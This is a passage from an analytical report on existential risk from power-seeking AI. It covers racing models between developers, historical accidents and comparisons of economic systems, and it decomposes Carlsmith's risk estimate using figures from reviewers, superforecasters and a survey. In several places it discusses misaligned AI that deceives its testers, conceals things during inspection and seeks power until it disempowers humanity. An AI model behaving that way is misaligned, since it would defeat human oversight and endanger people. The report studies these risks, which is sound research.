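The arguments so far concern one decision-maker at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rivals affect one another's safety. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

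The number µ represents how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When µ is large, the most skilled team usually wins and the others gain little by skimping on safety. When µ is close to zero, the teams are almost equally skilled and the least careful one wins.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team does not mind who wins if its enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

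Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this was close to the situation when they wrote, because AI developers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, since the AI works with probability *s* and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − *e*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

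(*s* × *e*) / µ = 1 / *n*, so *s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

If µ / (*e* × *n*) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ / (*e* × *n*). Either outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own safety while the others keep theirs.

With µ set to 1, two teams that each have an enmity of 1 choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take no risks, but five still produce a 60% chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's capability. The table applies the model's formulas with µ = 1.

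| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the race is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. When every team's capability is public, the leading team is careful only if it has a comfortable lead. Anthropic similarly promises to delay a dangerous model while no competitor is close behind.

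More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Extra teams can then make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five.

These formulas do not include ownership, so a team could be a company, a ministry or a cooperative, and the results would be the same for the same numbers. An economic system can change the results only by changing those numbers or what the teams know about one another. State planning might merge a country's five companies into one national programme, and if another country did the same, two teams would be left. But the two governments might fear each other more than the companies did. When no team knows any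 team's capability, including its own, the danger depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams (*e* × *n*), so five companies with an enmity of 0.4 produce the same 50% chance of disaster as two states with an enmity of 1. Companies that would be ruined by a rival's success could also have a high enmity, so either arrangement could be the more dangerous one.

The percentages are not forecasts, because the model lets any team have complete safety by going slower, which assumes away the alignment problem. The teams also suffer fully from a disaster, so the model does not capture Venkatesh's point about harm to strangers. If companies ignore more of that harm than governments do, ownership would matter in a way the model leaves out.

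### Chernobyl, Sverdlovsk and the 737 MAX

Grunewald's two examples of Soviet carelessness are accidents at Chernobyl and Sverdlovsk. No shareholder stood to profit from the risks in either case.

In April 1986, the operators of a state-owned reactor at Chernobyl were running a safety test at low power, with several of its protections switched off. When operators inserted the control rods to shut the reactor down, the rods' graphite ends could briefly increase its power. Engineers at another Soviet plant had noticed this design flaw in 1983, and the chief designer had told the plants he would correct it. He didn't, apparently because people assumed the dangerous conditions would never occur. An international group of nuclear safety advisers at first blamed mainly the operators, but put much more weight on the design in a second report in 1992.

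Soviet officials also failed to admit what had happened at Sverdlovsk, where a military laboratory let anthrax spores escape into the air in 1979 and more than 60 people died. They blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. The Soviet Union had secretly expanded its biological weapons programme for years after joining the treaty that banned such weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later defected, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were doing the same, but the United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union, a planned economy, therefore took great risks out of fear of a rival that had already stopped competing.

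The Boeing 737 MAX is a comparable case from a market economy. Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient aircraft, and Boeing wanted to offer one quickly, without airlines having to pay for simulator training for their pilots. The new plane had software that could push its nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor, and Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing would probably have behaved differently without the market pressures of a competitor's product and its customers' training costs.

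At both Chernobyl and Boeing, some people inside the organisation knew about a dangerous feature that the operators did not know enough about. Boeing's motives for leaving them ignorant were largely commercial, while the Soviet designers seem to have been complacent, in a system that treated reactor faults as secrets. Taking away commercial motives would therefore remove one cause of such failures but would not prevent all of them.

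The systems differed more in how they corrected their mistakes. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, and the losses gave Boeing and other manufacturers a strong reason to avoid another such failure. Even this response was late, since the plane had kept flying for more than four months after the first crash. But the Soviet government hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk deaths for as long as it existed. Much of this difference comes from courts, newspapers and independent regulators, which depend on a country's political system as well as its economy, so a dictatorship with a market economy might lack them while a democracy with a large public sector would still have them.

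People remember these cases because they went badly, and nobody has counted how often each system handled dangerous technology well. Comparing accidents involving similar technology helps a little, but only two civil nuclear accidents have received the highest international severity rating. One was at the state-owned Chernobyl plant. The other was in 2011 at Fukushima, where the plant's private owner had not acted on estimates of larger tsunamis. One accident under each kind of ownership is far too few to show which is safer.

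The cases show that public ownership is not enough to make an organisation careful, but they cannot show how much a change of owner would alter Carlsmith's probabilities. Reactors and aircraft do not change their behaviour during an inspection, so people did all the concealing in these cases, whereas an APS system might also conceal things itself. People also had decades of experience with reactors and airliners, while AI developers will have much less with each new generation of systems.

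### China as the nearest comparison

China has the closest thing today to a large AI industry under a different economic system, but its economy is not planned as the Soviet Union's was. The government sets targets, steers investment and can stop a product from reaching the public, but many of the best-known laboratories are private. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Moonshot is a start-up with outside investors, and Alibaba is a listed company. They compete with one another for customers, as American companies do.

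State direction does not seem to have made China reluctant to use AI. In August 2025 its cabinet published a plan called "AI Plus", which aimed to have AI devices and agents in use across more than 70% of the relevant parts of the economy by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The officials who set these targets will not earn the profits. On the other hand, since 2023 companies have had to pass a government security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public. The assessment largely covers political content, but a government that can delay a product for that reason could also delay it because it was misaligned.

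Lovely mentioned claims, which he had not looked into closely, that China's Communist Party was less interested in AGI than in narrower tools that help it stay in power, such as facial recognition. If true, these claims would be some evidence for his suggestion that governments weigh stability against raw capability. They are less convincing as a description of China now, because the AI Plus plan promotes general-purpose agents, among other things.

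According to Schneier and Sanders, Chinese developers make smaller and more efficient models than the leading American ones and give them away. They describe this as a bet that cheap, open models will spread widely and perhaps increase China's influence. The difference should not be credited entirely to the economic system, because developers with fewer chips have good reason to build efficient models under any system. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Grunewald, writing about those controls, expected the gap between the best chips and the ones China could buy to grow. Giving models away is also risky, because a developer cannot recall downloaded copies if a model turns out to be dangerous.

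The US and Chinese governments now each treat the other's AI as a matter of national security. In October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempted technology that was already public, and the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. If the controls take effect, both countries will be using export controls against foreign rivals, though their economic systems differ.

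The United States and China have also started to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue and a channel for dealing with incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain under human control. In the racing model, such talks could lower enmity without changing who owns the teams, but it is too early to say whether they have.

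Switzerland has a smaller example of public development. Its research funders, universities and supercomputing centres built a model, Apertus, using only data licensed for the purpose, public computers and hydropower. Schneier and Sanders offer it as proof that developers can aim at a public good instead of private profit. However, Apertus is not among the most capable models, so its developers have not had to decide whether to release a model that might be dangerous while a rival prepared to release one.

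### Which reasons would survive

Some reasons specific to an economic system would almost disappear under state planning, while others would only weaken. The table compares today's competing companies with one state-run AI programme in each major country.

| Institutional reason | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Companies compete for customers and investors | System-specific, would almost vanish | State programmes do not need sales, though worker cooperatives in a market would |
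| Owners lobby against safety rules | System-specific, would almost vanish | There would be no private owners, but officials might resist rules on their own programme |
| Deployment brings profit | Weaker elsewhere | A state would value the income or savings, but the officials would not keep them |
| Most of the harm would fall on other people | Weaker elsewhere | A government has reason to count its citizens, but not foreigners or future people |
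| Many developers can each take the risk | Weaker elsewhere | Planners could merge laboratories within a country, but not across borders |
| Decision-makers have short horizons | Probably similar elsewhere | Officials also have deadlines and leave their posts |
| Another country might get there first | Present in any system with rivals | Military advantage does not depend on ownership |
| States fail to coordinate | Present in any system with rivals | No authority above them can enforce an agreement |
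| People make mistakes and hide bad news | Present even without rivals | Chernobyl and Sverdlovsk had no commercial cause |
| People want prestige, discoveries or cures | Present even without rivals | These motives for deployment need no competitor |

All of these reasons increase the risk. Lawsuits and lost customers reduce it, but state planning would weaken both. A state could replace some of that pressure by punishing its own managers for accidents. The Soviet government imprisoned several people after Chernobyl, including the plant's director, but punishment can also give people a reason to conceal later problems.

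National programmes would probably be somewhat safer than today's companies if the states running them trusted each other, since there would be fewer developers and each would take more of the harm into account. If the states expected a war, this advantage could disappear. Their rivalry could put each programme under as much pressure as the market now puts on companies, and military secrecy would make failures harder for outsiders to notice.

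The result also depends on how much of the present competition is between companies and how much between countries. A merger of American laboratories would relieve most of the pressure on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google if they are racing mainly against one another, but very little if they are racing mainly against China. Companies have an interest in presenting a commercial race as a national one, because governments are less likely to slow an industry they think they need for defence. Their public statements are therefore poor evidence of which race matters more to them.

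### A single developer for the whole world

The extreme case is a world with only one developer. In the racing model, a lone team wins whatever it does, so it gains nothing by skimping on safety and would choose to be completely safe. There would be no competition for customers or rivalry between states. The problem of many developers each taking a small risk would also disappear, provided that the single developer did not take a larger one.

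A sole developer could still fail, because it might not know how to align its system, or the system might deceive its testers. The Chernobyl accident happened even though the operators were not trying to beat a competitor that night. The developer might also be impatient, for example because it wanted to cure deadly diseases sooner. If it did deploy a misaligned system, nobody else would have an aligned one to help with the defence, so the disempowerment premise could become more likely even as high-impact failures became less likely.

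Ownership would still matter if there were a single developer without competitors. That developer might be a company with a worldwide monopoly or an agency accountable to every country. The company would still bear only a small part of the harm from a disaster, so Venkatesh's first argument would apply to it in full. The agency would have some reason to consider everyone alive, though not future generations. Comparing the two would isolate the effect of ownership better than the historical cases can, because neither has a rival, but there is no record of either.

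Such a world would also be hard to reach. Every state able to build APS systems would have to give up its own programme and trust the others to do the same, and somebody would have to detect secret projects. Large data centres are difficult to hide, but detection would become harder as researchers found ways to train capable systems with less computing power.

Replacing capitalism, even everywhere at once, would not automatically bring about any of this. The Soviet Union and China were both communist states with nuclear weapons in 1969, when their troops fought each other along the Ussuri River.

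## How much of the estimate rests on each kind of premise

Carlsmith's 5.1% can't be split into shares the way a household's spending can be split into rent and food, because it comes from multiplying the probabilities of six premises. Setting any one of those probabilities to zero would reduce the estimate to zero, so by that measure each premise accounts for 100% of it and the six shares add up to 600%. Halving the probabilities one at a time doesn't rank the premises either, because each change halves the estimate.

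Two narrower questions can be answered: which premises keep the estimate as low as 5%, and how far the estimate would move if people developed AI under another economic system. Carlsmith addresses neither question, so the calculations are this report's own, based on his figures.

### What keeps the estimate low

Someone who was certain of all six premises would put the risk at 100%. Carlsmith's doubts bring it down to 5.1%. Logarithms show how much of that reduction comes from each premise, because they turn multiplication into addition. If a premise has probability *p*, and *P* is the product of all six probabilities, then

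log share = −ln(*p*) / −ln(*P*)

A premise that is certain has a log share of zero, and the less likely a premise is, the larger its share.

A premise with a probability of 50% is as likely as one coin toss landing heads, and a premise with a probability of 25% is as likely as two tosses both landing heads. Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty is equivalent to 1.32 tosses and his whole estimate to 4.28, so alignment difficulty accounts for 1.32 / 4.28, or about 31%, of the total.

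| Premise | Probability | Equivalent coin tosses | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 0.62 | 14.5% |
| Incentives | 80% | 0.32 | 7.5% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 1.32 | 30.9% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 0.62 | 14.5% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 1.32 | 30.9% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 0.07 | 1.7% |
| All six | 5.1% | 4.28 | 100% |

Timelines and alignment difficulty together account for 45% of the total, and so do high-impact failures and disempowerment, because Carlsmith happened to assign probabilities of 65% and 40% in both pairs. Whichever side includes the incentives premise therefore has the larger share, 53% to 45%. Carlsmith's reasons for that premise are mostly technical, which gives the technical side the larger share.

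The lead means little because mixed premises account for most of the total. Only timelines and incentives are close to purely technical, and together they account for 22%. Alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment are mixed, and they account for 76%. The technical share could be anywhere from 22% to 98%, depending on how one divides those three between technical and institutional.

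Narrowing the range would require splitting the mixed premises into parts and giving each part a probability. The earlier invented example split alignment difficulty into a technical part with a probability of 50% and a partly institutional part with a probability of 80%, which would make about three quarters of the premise's share technical. Carlsmith did not split his premises this way.

Log shares are also easy to misread. They measure doubt about a premise, so they show how much the estimate would rise if the premise became certain, but not how much a reform would lower it. The 45% share for high-impact failures and disempowerment reflects the chance Carlsmith gives that people will avoid the failures or contain them. If he were certain that both would happen, his estimate would rise to about 20%. A reader with no faith in institutions might give both premises 100%, which would make their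 log shares zero, but could still believe that better institutions would remove most of the risk.

### Comparing two economic systems

Calculating how much a reform would help requires estimating all six probabilities again for the reformed economy, multiplying them, and comparing the product with the original one. No one seems to have published a second set of estimates, so the set in the next table is invented. It describes an economy in which developers do not compete for customers, people are less eager to automate powerful work, and decision-makers set stricter standards for what they deploy.

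| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Invented alternative | Part of the fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 0 |
| Incentives | 80% | 60% | 1.0 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 35% | 0.5 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 40% | 1.6 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| All six | 5.1% | 2.1% | 3.1 |

The risk falls by about 60%. If these figures were right, that share of the risk would be specific to the present economic system.

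Logarithms also divide the fall among the premises. For high-impact failures, the calculation is

ln(0.65 / 0.40) / ln(5.14 / 2.07) ≈ 0.49 / 0.91 ≈ 54%

The logarithms give the same answer whatever order the premises are changed in. It would be simpler to change one premise at a time and note how far the total drops, but the size of each drop depends on the order. Changing the premise about high-impact failures first lowers the total by 2.0 percentage points, and changing it last lowers it by only 1.3, because less risk is left by then.

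The high-impact failures premise accounts for more than half of the fall, although its share of the log total is only 14.5%. The disempowerment premise has twice that share but accounts for none of the fall, because the example does not change it. Anyone who used log shares to decide where a change of economic system would do the most good could therefore choose the wrong premise.

Lowering the probability of the incentives premise from 80% to 60% is probably the hardest change to defend, since that premise is mostly technical. If it stayed at 80%, the total would fall only to 2.8%.

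The alternative could also make things worse. If the new owners were so secretive that the probability of disempowerment rose from 40% to 60%, the total would be 3.1% instead of 2.1%. Disempowerment would have to rise to 99% to cancel out the whole improvement. Suppose instead that two hostile governments took over from the companies, with incentives and alignment difficulty unchanged, and that the probability of high-impact failures rose to 75% and of disempowerment to 50%. The risk would then be 7.4%, higher than under competing companies. These cases are as invented as the first, and the historical record of state-run technology does not make any of them clearly more realistic than the others.

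### If APS systems are certain to arrive

Recent progress has changed the timelines premise more than any other. Setting it to 100% and keeping Carlsmith's other figures gives the 7.9% mentioned at the start and also changes the log shares.

| Premise | Log share with timelines at 65% | Log share with timelines at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 14.5% | 0% |
| Incentives | 7.5% | 8.8% |
| Alignment difficulty | 30.9% | 36.1% |
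| High-impact failures | 14.5% | 17.0% |
| Disempowerment | 30.9% | 36.1% |
| Catastrophe | 1.7% | 2.0% |

High-impact failures and disempowerment now account for 53% of the total, against 45% for incentives and alignment difficulty. The more institutional premises now have the larger share, even though no institution has changed, because doubt about whether anyone could build APS systems no longer lowers the estimate. The estimate therefore depends more on whether people would handle the systems well.

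Substitution is much less sensitive to the timelines premise. The invented alternative still removes about 60% of the risk, because that premise is the same in both economies and cancels out. But the starting risk is higher, so it falls by 4.7 percentage points, from 7.9% to 3.2%, instead of by 3.1. Someone who thinks APS systems are coming soon therefore has more reason to care which economic system they arrive in, provided the alternative is safer.

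### Two routes to 2%

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review Carlsmith's draft and give their own probabilities for his premises. He collected the results in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Ten reviewers gave figures complete enough to calculate log shares. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those figures.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall estimate | Log share, first three premises | Log share, failures and disempowerment |
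|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% | 79% | 19% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 68% | 27% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% | 53% | 42% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 61% | 38% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 45% | 48% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% | 92% | 8% |
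| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% | 27% | 64% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 48% | 39% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 60% | 34% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 57% | 42% |

Two more reviewers don't fit the table. Nate Soares combined several of the premises and gave an overall estimate above 77%. An anonymous computer scientist left out alignment difficulty and gave an overall estimate below 0.001%.

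The overall estimate is not always the product of the premises' probabilities. Daniel Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he gave 65%, partly because he suspected that multiplying so many produces numbers that are too low. Ben Garfinkel used the product, 0.4%, but was surprised it was so low, since he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent.

The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team both put the risk at about 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace thought there was only a 10% chance that anyone could build APS systems by 2070. He also suspected that building one would require understanding its goals, and he doubted that developers would teach it those goals with anything as crude as training data. But if dangerous systems did arrive, he gave a 95% chance of high-impact failures and a 75% chance that these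 would lead to disempowerment.

The engineer expected APS systems to arrive (90%) and aligned ones to be much harder to build than misaligned ones (80%), but then gave high-impact failures only 10%. The main reason was that warning shots would let people correct the problem before it grew. The engineer also thought Carlsmith's comparison with climate change was misleading, because far fewer organisations will be able to build APS systems than can emit carbon. Another reason was technical: developers may need better control over an AI's decisions to make it more capable. So even the 64% in the engineer's row does not reflect only trust in institutions.

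New information about whether APS systems will arrive would change the two estimates by very different amounts. If their arrival were certain, Wallace's product would rise from 1.7% to 17%, and the engineer's only from 2.3% to 2.5%. Recent progress in AI has therefore made Wallace's old figure much less reassuring than the engineer's.

The two estimates would also respond differently to a change of economic system. If reckless developers raised the probability of high-impact failures to 95%, the engineer's estimate would rise to about 22%, and Wallace's would stay the same because he already gave 95%. If very careful developers lowered the probability to 5%, the engineer's estimate would halve, but Wallace's would fall to a nineteenth of its size. Better institutions would reduce Wallace's estimate proportionally more because he started with such a high probability of failure, even though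 the premises about failures and disempowerment account for only 8% of its log total.

In eight of the ten rows, the first three premises together have a larger log share than high-impact failures and disempowerment together. The count drops to six if the timelines premise is treated as certain, because much of several reviewers' optimism came from their timelines estimates. The change is clearest for Leopold Aschenbrenner, who gave the timelines premise a probability of 25%. Without that premise, the share of failures and disempowerment in his estimate rises from 39% to 53%.

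The widest gap in the table is between Kokotajlo and Thorstad, whose products differ by a factor of about two million. On a log scale, alignment difficulty accounts for 46% of the gap and disempowerment for 36%. Thorstad gave the alignment premise 0.1%. His review asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, a technical step he later criticised at length. For a reader who agrees with him, the economic system hardly matters, because multiplying the risk by ten would still leave it negligible.

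### What the superforecasters doubted

Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have superforecasters review the argument. Twenty-one took part, and Good Judgment listed ten of them as AI experts. They first worked alone, in September 2022, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in. Good Judgment reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023. The table gives the median for each premise at both stages. The log shares and products come from multiplying those medians.

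| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Log share, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% | 3.6% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% | 1.7% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% | 8.8% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% | 22.5% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% | 48.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% | 14.8% |
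| Product | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% | |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% | |

In May 2023 the superforecasters gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. But they gave the last three a combined probability of 0.5%, about one-fiftieth of his 25%. For disempowerment, one of those last three, his probability was eight times theirs.

Their overall estimate of 1% is about five times the product of their medians. This can happen even if everyone multiplies correctly. Suppose three people estimate two premises. One gives 20% and 100%, another gives 100% and 20%, and the third gives 20% to both. The median for each premise is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%. But the three people's own overall estimates are 20%, 20% and 4%, which have a median of 20%.

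Some forecasters did not get their overall estimate by multiplying their probabilities for the individual premises. One AI expert put the overall risk at 15%, although the expert's six premise probabilities multiply to 0.4%. Forecasters also disagreed far more widely than the medians suggest. Two were certain that aligned AI would be much harder to build than misaligned AI, but one put the probability of high-impact failures at 100% and the other at 0.001%.

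Still, high-impact failures and disempowerment account for about 71% of the log total in May 2023, up from 68% in September 2022. Superforecasters may expect dangerous AI and trust institutions to deal with it, but they could also have given those premises low probabilities for technical reasons, such as doubting that the systems would be capable enough to overpower anyone. Aschenbrenner's review combines both kinds of reason. He thought correction would be fairly easy unless AI improved very suddenly or many systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time, and he expected people to have good cybersecurity, control over computing power and help from other AI.

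A separate study provides some indirect evidence about superforecasters' reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about AI and sceptics, nine of whom (out of eleven) were superforecasters, and looked for the questions whose answers would most change each side's mind. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics' most important questions tended to concern the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Because such a demonstration would be evidence about the technology, this suggests that the sceptics doubted, at least in part, whether AI would behave as Carlsmith fears, although they were not necessarily the people who reviewed his argument.

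Good Judgment's own first round is weak evidence for the same conclusion. The AI experts' median estimate for high-impact failures was 13.5%, compared with 40% for the other eleven forecasters. The groups are too small to show that knowledge of AI explains the difference, but if it does, some of the optimism was probably about the technology.

The deadline may explain some of the rest. Each premise has to come true by 2070, so a forecaster who expected APS systems in 2060 would leave only ten years for failures to grow into disempowerment. Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about a longer period. Assuming that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would destroy or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. The questions differ in other ways, so the 6% and the 1% are not directly comparable. But the collaboration found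 that worried people and sceptics disagreed less about longer periods, which fits the idea that they disagree partly about speed.

The superforecasters' 40% for the catastrophe premise accounts for another 15% of the log total. Carlsmith considered this premise substantially a matter of ethics, which was one of his reasons for not deferring to them on it. He said the written reviews had not changed his view much, though the project had left him somewhat more sceptical of it.

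The evidence supports reading the 71% as doubt that misaligned AI would get very far by 2070. It does not show how much of that doubt reflects confidence in institutions, or whether superforecasters would be more or less confident under another economic system.

### Bates's survey

For his entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, Bates adapted Carlsmith's premises to the contest's question and put them to people who follow the debate about AI risk. Forty-two answered, of whom 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert. Respondents assumed that someone had invented artificial general intelligence and ignored the 2070 deadline. Bates also added a premise that nobody would deliberately give the AI a catastrophic task, so that the result would cover only AI that was out of control.

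| Premise | Average of all 42 | Average of the 14 experts | Log share, all 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% | 1.7% |
| Aligned AI much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% | 18.9% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% | 28.0% |
| It meets inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% | 9.6% |
| Its power grows until it disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% | 33.5% |
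| The result is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% | 8.2% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% | |
| Overall estimate when asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% | |

The added premise looks institutional because it depends on what people choose to do with AI, and it has the second-largest log share. But if better institutions made deliberate misuse less likely, the premise's probability would rise, and so would the product. Out-of-control AI would seem more dangerous only because fewer catastrophes were classified as misuse. Anyone using this chain to compare the safety of economic systems would need to add the two kinds of catastrophe together.

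Bates attributed almost all of the difference between the experts and the whole group to the disempowerment premise. On a logarithmic scale, that premise accounts for about 62% of the difference and the premise about deliberate misuse for another 22%. Bates thought the experts might be more pessimistic because people who already find AI alarming are more likely to take the time to become experts in it.

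His headline result was a risk of 1.6%, less than a tenth of the 18.7%, though both figures came from the same survey answers. To get the lower one, he picked an answer to each premise at random, not necessarily from the same person, and multiplied them. He repeated this 5,000 times to simulate 5,000 worlds, following a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why humans see no alien civilisations. The risk was below 3% in slightly more than half of the simulated worlds and 50% or more in about 5% of them. A single very low answer made the risk in a world low, even if the answers to the other premises were high.

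Bates summarised the simulated worlds with the geometric mean of their odds, which gives very low risks much more influence than an ordinary average does. He puts the ordinary average at around 15%, so most of the drop comes from the choice of average.

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the geometric mean of the odds is the wrong average for estimating the chance of a catastrophe. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the chance of catastrophe is 25%, and someone who had to bet should use that figure. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. Bates replied that the geometric mean is a reasonable way to pool forecasts from different people, which was partly what he was doing, but he conceded that he had no principled reason to prefer it here. He cared more about the spread of results than about any average.

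The objection seems right about the 1.6%, but it doesn't affect his point that a middling average can hide many fairly safe possibilities and a few terrible ones.

Random mixing also treats a person's answers as unrelated to one another, a problem Bates acknowledged. Someone who expects alignment to be hard may also expect people to fail to contain the AI, perhaps because both beliefs come from expecting very rapid progress. Mixing breaks up such combinations, both alarming and reassuring. Bates thought that a better statistician could fix the method but that he couldn't.

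He then compared the safe worlds, with a risk below 3%, to the dangerous ones, with a risk above 35%, to see which premises distinguished them. A low probability for either alignment difficulty or disempowerment was a good sign of a safe world. The incentives premise was almost useless for this, because its probabilities looked much the same in both groups.

Incentives could still matter despite this result, which the survey could hardly have avoided. Nearly everyone was close to certain that there would be strong incentives to build the technology, so the premise varied too little to separate one world from another. Its log share is tiny for the same reason. Bates did not ask how strong the incentives would be under a different economic system. If the answer for such a system were 49% instead of 97%, and the other averages stayed the same, the product would fall from 18.7% to about 9.4%.

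## Estimates built on other argument structures

In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe requires every premise to be true, so doubt about any one of them lowers the estimate. His written reviewers and the superforecasters mostly assigned probabilities to those same premises. Other authors start from what survival would require, or add up separate routes to disaster, which changes how technical or institutional the risk appears. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, describes both the structure of catastrophe scenarios and the values that go into them as contested.

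### If survival needs several things to go right

Two of Carlsmith's reviewers disliked the structure of the argument. One of them, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats the risk as disjunctive, meaning any one of several failures could cause a catastrophe. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short reference entry, uses Carlsmith and Soares as examples of the two approaches.

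Eli Lifland compared the problem to a strategy board game, in which good players aim for positions from which they are confident of winning. For AI, that would be a position in which nobody anywhere deploys a system that disempowers humanity. Lifland thought Carlsmith's premises lead readers to picture one dangerous system or set of systems, and to forget how many developers would have to refrain from deploying one. Carlsmith agreed that he could have stressed this more, but he did not want to estimate the chance of a good future in general, because that would include misuse, other disasters and mediocre outcomes.

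The same probabilities can produce very different risk estimates, depending on how an argument combines them. Suppose engineers have an 80% chance of making AI safe, institutions have a 50% chance of handling it well, and the two are independent. If either success is enough to prevent catastrophe, the risk is the chance that both fail, or 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. If both successes are needed, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, so the risk is 60%.

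| | Either success is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe | 10% | 60% |
| What the log shares divide | Doubt about catastrophe | Doubt about survival |
| Technical log share | 70% | 24% |
| Institutional log share | 30% | 76% |
| Risk if institutions improve from 50% to 90% | 2% | 28% |

The reliability of engineers and institutions is the same in both columns, but good engineering accounts for most of the safety in the first, and poor institutions account for most of the danger in the second.

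The technology partly determines which column is closer to the truth. If one careless developer could cause a catastrophe, a safe method would not be enough unless institutions made everyone use it. If the method were cheap enough that everyone used it anyway, or if aligned systems could easily defeat misaligned ones, good engineering might be enough by itself.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Splitting an event into many stages can also make it seem less likely than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages, and a 50% chance of surviving each comes to about 2%. But a candidate who survived three stages would have been stronger than he looked in August, so his chance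 of surviving the fourth should have been well above 50%. Trump won the nomination, though one surprising result can't prove that 2% was wrong at the time.

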